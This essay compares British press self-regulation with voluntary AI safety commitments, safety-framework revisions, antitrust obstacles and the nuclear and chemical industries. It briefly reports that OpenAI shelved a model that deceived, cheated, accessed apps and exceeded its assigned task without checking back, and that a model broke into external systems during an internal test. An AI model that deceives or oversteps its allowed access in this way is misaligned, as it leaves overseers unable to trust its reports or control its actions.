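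Outsiders can still be easier to test than members, because many of them publish their models' weights. A tester can download these models and examine them without permission or a time limit. Testers may therefore be more likely to find a dangerous capability in them than in a member's closed model, even though the developer owes the testers nothing. The Authority could follow the press councils that rule on non-members and publish its results for any model that businesses are considering using.

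The Authority would publish those results too late for the model to be recalled, but they could still affect who bought it or built on it. The bigger risk is to the Authority's credibility, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be paying for unfavourable reports on free competitors to their own products, and Cohere's chief executive already calls them a cartel. To have any chance of being believed, the Authority would have to run the same tests on its founders' models and publish those results too.

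## Whether promises last when the threat of legislation fades

Voluntary bodies can impose few penalties, so much of the pressure on their members comes from the fear of legislation. Critics of the British press argue that its regulators improved only when politicians threatened them, and slackened once the politicians lost interest. The evidence that threats bring reform is much stronger than the evidence that reforms wear off afterwards.

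### Seventy years of inquiries

| Years | Threat | What the industry changed | After the threat passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–53 | A Royal Commission recommended a press council, and an MP later introduced a bill to impose one | It opened the General Council of the Press in 1953 | For a decade the council had none of the lay members the commission wanted |
| 1961–64 | A second Royal Commission warned that Parliament might have to act | It appointed an outside chairman and gave lay members a fifth of the seats | The council kept these changes but gained no new penalties |
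| 1970–78 | A government committee on privacy and a third Royal Commission criticised the council | It gave lay members half the seats, in stages | The council refused to write the code the commission wanted, and newspapers came to ridicule its rulings |
| 1989–91 | MPs introduced bills on privacy and a right of reply, and Calcutt's committee offered a last chance | It replaced the council with the PCC and adopted a written code | Publishers left out the harder parts of Calcutt's plan |
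| 1993–95 | Calcutt recommended a statutory tribunal | The PCC gained a lay majority and a commissioner for privacy | Ministers decided not to legislate, and the PCC later missed phone hacking |
| 2011–24 | Leveson reported, and Parliament passed section 40, which put pressure on publishers through legal costs | It replaced the PCC with IPSO, which can fine publishers | Ministers shelved section 40 in 2018 and Parliament repealed it in 2024; IPSO has never fined anyone |

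In every row, the industry changed its regulator after an official inquiry, usually by less than the inquiry recommended. The first row is the most informative because publishers had plenty of time to act on their own. The Royal Commission reported in 1949, but the industry argued about the proposal for more than three years and agreed on a council only after C. J. Simmons, a Labour MP, introduced his bill.

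Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2018. Ministers had just given up on section 40, but the Commons was about to vote on a second public inquiry into the press. That spring IPSO announced that the main national newspapers would accept compulsory low-cost arbitration. The government defeated the proposal for an inquiry by nine votes.

Evidence that self-regulation weakened once the threat faded is harder to find. Publishers kept the lay seats and the written code, and IPSO still has its power to fine. But publishers stopped adding to the reforms, and the regulators made little use of their new powers. IPSO's visible work did not decline after the repeal of section 40. It investigated as many complaints in 2025 as in 2023, the last full year before the repeal, when both years are counted the same way. This is weak evidence either way, because few publishers can still have feared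 section 40 by 2024.

One recent change does look like a retreat. The Press Recognition Panel reports that IPSO has changed its regulations so it can reject more complaints without writing to the complainant to explain why. The panel thinks this will make IPSO's decisions harder to challenge. But IPSO receives thousands of near-identical complaints about single articles, and it might have wanted to avoid writing all those letters even if Parliament had still been threatening to legislate.

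### Scandals without threats, and threats without scandals

The table doesn't establish that political threats caused the reforms, because a scandal can lead to both an inquiry and a reform. Newspapers might have reformed out of embarrassment even if no politician had threatened them. Cases where newspapers faced only embarrassment or only a threat would help separate the two explanations.

The first Royal Commission is close to an example of a threat without a scandal. MPs wanted it mainly because they worried that a few owners controlled too many newspapers. The industry founded a council only when a bill was before Parliament.

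Photographers had been chasing Diana, Princess of Wales, when her car crashed in August 1997, killing her. The public was furious with the tabloids, but Tony Blair's government showed little interest in a privacy law. Editors still rewrote the code within months, with stricter rules on harassment and on children, though they left the PCC's structure alone. In 2003 the Information Commissioner privately warned the PCC, without public anger or a bill to back up the warning, and the PCC did little about it.

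These three cases suggest that public anger is enough to improve an industry's rules, but that changing who controls the regulator takes the prospect of a law. Three cases are too few to confirm the pattern.

The Nordic countries are a bigger problem for the claim. Sweden has had a press council since 1916, Norway since 1928 and Finland since 1968, and none has been repeatedly discredited and replaced as Britain's were. Threats of legislation played some part even there, since Sweden created its ombudsman and admitted lay members in 1969, after politicians had begun to discuss tighter press laws. But the Swedish system also took in broadcasters in 2020, with no obvious threat of legislation.

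Several things probably sustained these councils between threats of legislation. Journalists' organisations helped to found and run them, so owners could not easily let them decline. Most Nordic newspapers relied on subscribers, and a paper that has already sold a year's subscription gains less from one intrusive front page than a British tabloid competing at the newsstand. Subscriptions can't be the whole explanation, because the Nordic evening tabloids sold single copies and also belonged to the councils. Swedish publishers also have strong constitutional protection, and a respected council helps them argue against weakening it. The possibility of losing that protection is a kind of permanent threat, though a much less overt one than a Royal Commission.

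A voluntary system can last without repeated emergencies if its members have only modest reasons to break its rules and steady reasons to follow them. It is much less clear whether the threat of legislation can create those conditions where they are missing.

### How companies scored on the 2023 promises

Enough time has passed to check whether AI companies kept their first major promises to a government. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken word for word from the text. One item was whether the company had a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model.

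A company earned a point if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had done what the item required. The researchers searched for documents by hand and with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and news reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

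| When they signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |
| All 16 | | 53.3% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7), Microsoft (73.3), and Amazon and Meta (both 66.7). Apple scored lowest, but it also had the least time, since it signed only five months before the cut-off.

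Companies that signed early, in July 2023, scored higher on average, but signing early may not be the reason. Six of the seven took the top six places, and they were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Most of them are very large companies. The seventh, Inflection, is much smaller and scored only 36.7 per cent. The study therefore can't separate the effect of signing early from that of belonging to the Forum or having more people to write safety documents. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments.

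The weakest commitment was the one to protect model weights against theft. Companies averaged 17 per cent on it and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34.4 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Some single items did worse still:

- Only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect insider threats.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government.
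- Only the same two showed that they had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments.
- No company satisfied the item on helping citizens understand the technology.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway. The 92.2 per cent average for marking AI-generated audio and images is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9 per cent.

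These scores measure what companies disclosed, so they can understate or overstate what companies did. A company that guarded its weights well but kept quiet about it would score zero, even though it would have a good reason for silence, since the details could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company did other things that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

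A company could also keep a promise without becoming any safer. When the commitments were new, Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments did not specify how safety test results should affect the decision to release a model. A company that tested a model, found a serious danger and released it anyway could still have earned the points for testing.

The study's main limitation on the question of fading threats is that it covers documents only up to 31 December 2024, three weeks before President Biden left office. It gives one snapshot of how companies behaved under the government to which they had made the promises, and doesn't show how they behaved afterwards. Because the researchers published their reasons for every score, someone could score the same 30 items again for 2026. Lower scores for the same companies would be the best evidence yet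 that AI companies keep their promises less well over time.

### Rewriting the safety frameworks

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025. The following month, Wildeford argued in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that such commitments work partly because a company that goes back on one risks public anger and government action. This implicit threat depends on people paying attention. Wildeford's example of what can happen when they don't is Google, which promised in 2018, after protests by its staff, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It had just withdrawn that promise, citing competition and the state of the world.

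Safety frameworks provide a better record, because companies publish each new version. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions since the first version in September 2023, five of them in 2026. The table shows the more important changes since the start of 2025, along with two by other companies for comparison.

| Date | Company | What it loosened | What it tightened or added |
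|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | It no longer promised to design tests for the next safety level in advance | A threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Clearer criteria for which dangers to track |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Its security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders | |
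| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | | A threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It dropped the commitment to pause | Regular public reports on risk and a list of safety goals |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | | A trust with no financial stake in the company could demand outside review of the reports |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Fewer employees had to receive the unredacted reports | It had to disclose when it removed material from a public report |

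When the federal threat receded, the companies added some duties to their frameworks and removed others. Most of the additions concern what a company will study or publish, while the most important removals concern what it must do or refrain from doing.

The dates fit the theory only roughly. Anthropic's original policy let it relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version widened this exception to cover any competitor that was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. That version came out in October 2024, before Trump's election. California's governor had vetoed a strict AI safety bill two weeks earlier, but Anthropic had presumably started drafting the change before the veto.

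### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If it could not build them in time, it would have to stop. The new version turned many of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic would follow only under certain conditions.

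Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it had trouble persuading anyone else to act. A single company probably could not put in place some of the safeguards that later models would need, because protection against the most capable spies would require help from governments. The third reason was "an anti-regulatory political climate".

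Anthropic still promises to delay a sufficiently powerful model (roughly, one able to automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams) if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it doesn't promise one. Those cases include a close race with a careless rival, when outsiders would most want a promise.

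Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had described the old policy as binding. Williams and Freund point out that the commitment had always been conditional because of the exception for competitors, but they also fault Anthropic for letting people believe it was firm. That seems right, because a promise with an escape clause in a footnote still has value to the people who rely on it, and much of this promise's value came from the belief that Anthropic would stop.

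Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model was dangerous, since admitting it would have triggered very expensive safeguards. Anthropic kept all its existing protections. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

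Anthropic has met at least one of the new goals. It aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards as all the outsiders in its reward programme together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was not binding, and no federal law was in prospect when Anthropic set it. But the goal was also useful to the company and would not have delayed a product, so it is a much easier test than a pause.

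The episode shows that the prospect of a law can support a promise in a way the British table does not capture. British publishers reformed because they feared a law, whereas Anthropic had hoped for one because it would also bind rivals, so Anthropic would lose less ground by pausing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. When legislation becomes less likely, the promise weakens in both cases, because a reluctant company loses a reason to behave and a willing one loses the assurance that others will behave too.

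A willing company is hard to tell from a reluctant one, since both can blame their competitors. One partial test is whether the company lobbies for the law it says it needs. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its own reasoning implied.

Laws have had a more lasting effect on the frameworks than threats of legislation. California and the European Union now require some of what companies used to offer voluntarily, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet those requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the legal duties, while its older Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. This arrangement keeps a minimum in place whatever happens in Washington. It may also let a company weaken its more ambitious promises without changing the document that regulators read.

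### Models that companies held back

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the idea that promises last only under threat. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. The model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

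OpenAI's own tests had led to the decision. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions.

OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is evidence against the view that companies never act on their own tests. OpenAI had described the model as state of the art in several fields. No regulator is known to have ordered the company to hold it back, and the Joint Commitment did not exist until the next day.

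Still, the decision probably cost OpenAI less than it seems. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two further models the week before, so it had plenty to sell. Deception also makes a model less attractive to customers, because a business that lets a model work unsupervised doesn't want it to lie about what it has done. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that endangered only third parties, for example by being too helpful with biology.

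OpenAI was also under some legal constraint, because California requires it to follow its published framework. The company could have faced legal trouble if releasing the model had violated that framework, though it is unclear whether the failed tests were part of it. The public also learned of the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it, so other models may have been shelved, or released despite doing badly, without the public knowing.

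That summer, OpenAI had already paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and begun to rewrite its safety rules after an unreleased model got into external systems during an internal hacking test (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). The pause followed an embarrassing incident, much as the editors' new code followed Diana's death.

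In November, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from that month to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Dario Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

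Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that smaller-scale research continues during Anthropic's delay and will make up some of the lost time. But Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety and security, which is harder to dismiss as a gesture. The company will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to help develop better ones, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

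The previous June, Anthropic had argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going (The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*), but it then delayed on its own. So a company can weaken a promise and later behave more cautiously than the remaining promise requires. The delay in November 2026 was good news, but it doesn't help regulators or rivals predict Anthropic's conduct in 2028. They could plan around a commitment, but a voluntary delay may end whenever the company changes its mind.

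### The new Congress

Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, less than four weeks after Democrats had won both houses of Congress. The threat of legislation was rising again, so the timing fits the theory. But this is weak evidence, because Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, and a company that asks for a law may not be trying to avoid one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the delay and other steps as "a demonstration" of support for legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on using AI to improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. The legislation would let government agencies block a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities.

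The election makes such a law more likely, though not yet likely. Democrats take control in January 2027, but President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house. State law complicates the bargaining. Companies that dislike following many different state laws may accept a federal law if it overrides the state ones, but Amodei wants a federal bill to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

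Congress can put pressure on the companies without passing legislation. From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and demand internal documents, including emails, without the president's signature. The PCC could not demand documents, so it had to take an editor's word about phone hacking.

British experience also suggests that the threat of legislation can bring change even if no law passes. Simmons's bill never passed and Calcutt's tribunal was never set up, yet publishers changed their regulator both times. If AI companies respond in the same way, the Standards Authority's founders will be most open to outside directors, secure funding and real penalties while the new Congress is drafting bills, which is about when the Authority is due to open. OpenAI has promised to build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support", and a deadlock in Congress would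 show whether the company means to keep tightening them.

IPSO has not used its power to open a standards investigation, which is also relevant to anyone negotiating with the founders in 2027. A rule that only allows the Authority to investigate a serious incident could also go unused once Congress loses interest. A rule that requires it to open an investigation within, say, 30 days of any reported break-in by a model would be harder to neglect, because outsiders could see when the Authority had missed the deadline.

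## How far AI companies resemble newspapers

Newspapers may be the wrong precedent for AI companies. A misleading headline embarrasses someone and can be corrected the next day, whereas a frontier model might help a terrorist make a biological weapon. AI developers also compete with laboratories on other continents. Anyone who finds these differences decisive would look to the regulation of reactors, aircraft and chemical plants for guidance, and would expect to learn little from seventy years of debate about tabloids.

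The objection is partly right, but some of the differences make a voluntary AI body more promising than a press council, while others make it less so.

### Few companies and large harms

IPSO covers hundreds of titles, but only six companies signed the Joint Commitment. Small groups are easier to organise. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that in a large group each member leaves the work to the others, but in a small group one member may gain enough from the result to pay for it alone. Google, for example, might fund a standards body alone if it feared that a rival's disaster would lead to harsh laws for every company.

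A handful of groups own most of Britain's national press, so the difference in number between newspapers and AI companies is smaller than it looks. The members of a small body can also more easily write rules that suit themselves. RAND, a research organisation that studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, warns that very strict requirements could shut out small firms. A body with six members is therefore probably easier to start than a press council but harder to keep independent.

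The best defence of press councils is the free-speech objection to regulation. That objection is weaker for AI, so the threat of a law is more believable. A British minister who wanted to regulate newspapers had to expect hostile front pages before the next election. AI companies can spend heavily on campaigns, but they don't control what newspapers print.

The scale of possible harm matters more than either of these. Press councils act after publication, which is tolerable because most of the damage is limited. IPSO found 53 breaches in 2025, and nobody feared a disaster. Suppose that an AI standards body also failed to prevent 50 breaches a year, and that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance (a made-up figure) of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5 per cent in a year (1 − 0.999^50) and 39 per cent over ten years. A failure rate that is acceptable for newspapers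 could therefore be far too high for AI. The body would need the power to act before a company releases a model, a power that press councils rightly lack over publication.

Large harms also give companies a reason to police one another. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that failing to self-regulate often hurts the whole industry. Phone hacking, which most people associated with one Sunday tabloid, led to the Leveson Inquiry into the press as a whole. But an AI company may gain customers from a rival's smaller mishaps, so companies have more reason to police one another over disasters than over the near misses that come before them.

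### Technical change and foreign rivals

The Editors' Code can go for years with few changes because intruding on a grieving family is much the same act as it was in 1991. AI changes faster, and METR estimates that the length of the software tasks models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, if a committee took six months to agree on a new test, models could by the end complete tasks nearly three times as long as when it started.

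The speed at which AI systems change strengthens the case for experts over a slow legislature, but it also means that whatever the experts certify goes out of date sooner. IPSO's ruling on the headline "Queen backs Brexit" is as sound today as it was in 2016, but a safety certificate may mean little once the developer has given the model new tools.

Foreign competition is a clearer disadvantage for a voluntary body. A British tabloid's main rivals were other British tabloids, which faced the same libel law and mostly belonged to the same council. American AI companies also compete with Chinese developers, some of which give their models away. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conditions for a useful pause. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and check that the others had stopped. No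 press council ever had to arrange such an agreement. An American statute could not arrange one either, though it could control which models companies sell in the United States.

### Customers, investors and insurers

Business customers could give an AI standards body influence that press councils seldom had. Newspapers' business customers were advertisers. In July 2011 Ford and others withdrew their advertisements from the *News of the World* within days of the report that the paper had hacked Milly Dowler's phone, and the publisher announced that week that it would close the paper. These advertisers had bought space for years without asking how the paper got its stories. They could punish the paper faster than any regulator could, but only for conduct they knew about.

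Companies that buy AI may ask more questions. Many businesses won't buy cloud software until the seller produces a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the seller's security controls, even though no general law requires these reports. A certified AI audit could spread the same way.

Customers ask mainly about risks to themselves. A bank wants to know whether a model will leak its data, but has much less reason to ask whether the model would help a stranger grow a pathogen. Investors' incentives depend on what else they own. Someone who owns shares only in Anthropic gains if it releases a model first, whereas a pension fund with shares across the whole economy could lose far more from a catastrophe than it gained from Anthropic's lead.

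Insurers are more promising because they pay for harm to third parties. But they can also refuse to cover a risk, and then they have no reason to inspect it. In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, sought permission to exclude AI from some of their policies.

### Competition law

A newspaper that prints a correction doesn't sell fewer newspapers, so press councils rarely worry competition authorities. But an agreement between AI companies to delay their models restricts what customers can buy, and one of the main purposes of competition law is to prevent such agreements.

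Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements between rivals to limit output, as illegal *per se*, so companies cannot defend them by explaining their reasons. Felstead thinks a court could see a joint pause as an agreement of this kind. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings.

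Much depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. Felstead compares versions of it:

| Version | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | A company can carry on |
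| Each company has a contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test still holds up another's product |
| The companies agree with one another to pause | High | A court may refuse to hear the safety argument |

Anything that binds companies to a pause, such as a firm commitment or a penalty for breaking it, is also evidence of an agreement between competitors. Cautious lawyers will therefore steer the Standards Authority towards what press councils do, such as publishing standards and announcing findings, and away from halting releases.

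Even standards carry some legal risk. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable under antitrust law for a letter about its boiler code. An executive at a boiler-parts company had used his place on one of the society's committees to help produce the letter, which his company then used to persuade customers that a rival's device was unsafe. Cohere's chief executive fears that the AI companies will do something similar. Outside experts on the Authority's committees would give it some legal protection and improve its reputation.

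Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, which could have harmed their paying subscribers. The allegation is unproven, but private claimants can seek triple damages, so companies have reason to fear even a case they expect to win.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have proposed a narrow exemption. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could share information about severe dangers, including weapons of mass destruction and models that escape human control. They could also agree to delay a model without the Justice Department's approval, provided they first gave it written notice of the risk and the planned restrictions. If sued, the companies would have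 to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce the risk. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the danger overall, for example by letting a careless rival catch up.

The burden of proof is a sensible safeguard, but the secrecy is harder to defend. The bill would exempt the notices from freedom of information requests, so the public might never learn that companies had agreed to hold a model back, or why.

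*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports legislation because companies that don't know what antitrust law allows may avoid legitimate cooperation. Senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse.

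The suspicion is reasonable, since a pause agreed among the leading companies could preserve their lead. But a company that sincerely wanted a slowdown would need permission to cooperate until Congress passed a law, so it could consistently ask for both the permission and the law.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The Standards Authority could ask for one before it opens, although a letter would not stop private claimants or state attorneys general from suing. There is no general guidance because the antitrust agencies withdrew their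 guidelines on cooperation between competitors during the last weeks of the Biden administration. The agencies have begun consulting on new guidelines, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, has asked that these cover AI safety.

A statute would solve most of the problem with competition law. Felstead argues that if Congress required developers to stop at a certain threshold, obeying the requirement would plainly not be a conspiracy. FINRA already has similar statutory protection. Competition law thus gives a voluntary AI body a reason, which press councils never had, to want a public supervisor.

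### Aviation

Several industries with dangerous technology have partly regulated themselves, some of them well. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied aviation and nuclear power using regulatory documents, expert assessments, accident statistics and case histories. They drew four lessons from each industry and used them to make five recommendations for AI industry bodies and two for national regulators. They concluded that voluntary initiatives can play an important role because the companies have the expertise and resources to deal with new risks.

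Simpson and his co-authors chose two industries in which joint safety work had been central to better results, so their study is evidence of how voluntary schemes can work but can't be used to estimate how often they do. Both industries also had strong public regulators throughout.

The American system for pilots to report their own mistakes shows how voluntary reporting can depend on a regulator. NASA has collected these reports in confidence since 1976. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will generally not impose a penalty for it. Reporting is voluntary, but the promise of leniency is valuable only because the FAA can otherwise fine pilots or suspend their licences. The Standards Authority also plans to collect incident reports, but it would have little leniency to offer companies because they face few penalties.

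Aviation also shows the risk of relying on a company's experts. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

### How nuclear plants inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the most successful self-regulator in a dangerous industry. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They fund and oversee it. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced operators from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant, watching people work and checking what they see against INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant. A nuclear consultant told E&E News that these reviews go "well beyond" what government inspectors do (*A critical moment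 for the nuclear safety policeman*).

INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them among the companies' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. A press council relies on publicity instead. Private shame works at INPO partly because the colleagues have so much at stake. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says the industry supports INPO because it recognizes that one company's actions affect all the others.

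That shared exposure is partly financial. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must help pay for an accident anywhere in the country if the damages exceed the plant's own insurance. The engineer and nuclear advocate Jack Devanney calls the plants one another's insurers and says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He goes too far in calling the law a "suicide pact", at least for 1979, when an owner owed at most $5 million per reactor. Fear of losing public consent for nuclear power was probably a stronger motive than the financial risk. But insurers did make it very costly to leave INPO, and no press council has managed to make leaving that costly.

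INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects plants and can fine their owners, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its problems fixed. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure helped to remove them, but only after a public regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

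An AI version of INPO would lack some of these supports. In 1979 most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so an inspector from one company could visit another's control room without gaining a competitive advantage. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn a lot that OpenAI could use. The Authority could employ its own inspectors instead, but it would have to compete with the laboratories to hire them. A safer nuclear plant also tends to be more profitable because it shuts down less often. Some AI safety work pays for itself too, but delaying a popular model does not.

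Proposals to copy INPO sometimes leave out its less comfortable features. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill might recommend a body like INPO for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation. The oil industry created a safety centre the following year, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobby group.

### The chemical industry's promise

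Responsible Care was much more like the AI companies' present commitments. The American chemical industry's trade association launched it in 1989, five years after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required each company to work on reducing its pollution but didn't say by how much. Each member set its own targets and assessed its own progress, much as each signatory of the Joint Commitment chooses its own controls. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but never did so in the programme's first decade.

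Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the reports on toxic emissions that American law requires from factories above a certain size. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies belonged to the programme, and the rest served as the comparison group. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and type of production.

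On average, members polluted more than similar non-members when the programme began. They did not improve faster afterwards, and in some estimates they improved more slowly. In one company-level estimate, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that membership could act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders found it harder to tell a careful company from a careless one once both had signed the same codes.

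The evidence that the programme failed to speed up its members' progress is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, members' slower progress relative to the rest of the industry was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The programme may also have helped indirectly by drawing attention to companies that had not joined. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

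King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's programme with INPO, which had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant. In one case, the NRC ordered a shutdown. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but don't belong to the industry. The chemical industry later moved in this direction by introducing outside verification. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, mentions a federal report that partly credits their research for this change.

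Nobody could do the same study on AI companies today. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law made both report the same kinds of emissions. If all large AI developers had to publish comparable records of incidents and safety tests, researchers could find out within a few years whether members of the Standards Authority behaved better than non-members.

### Which press lessons apply to AI

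| Lesson from press councils | For AI companies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
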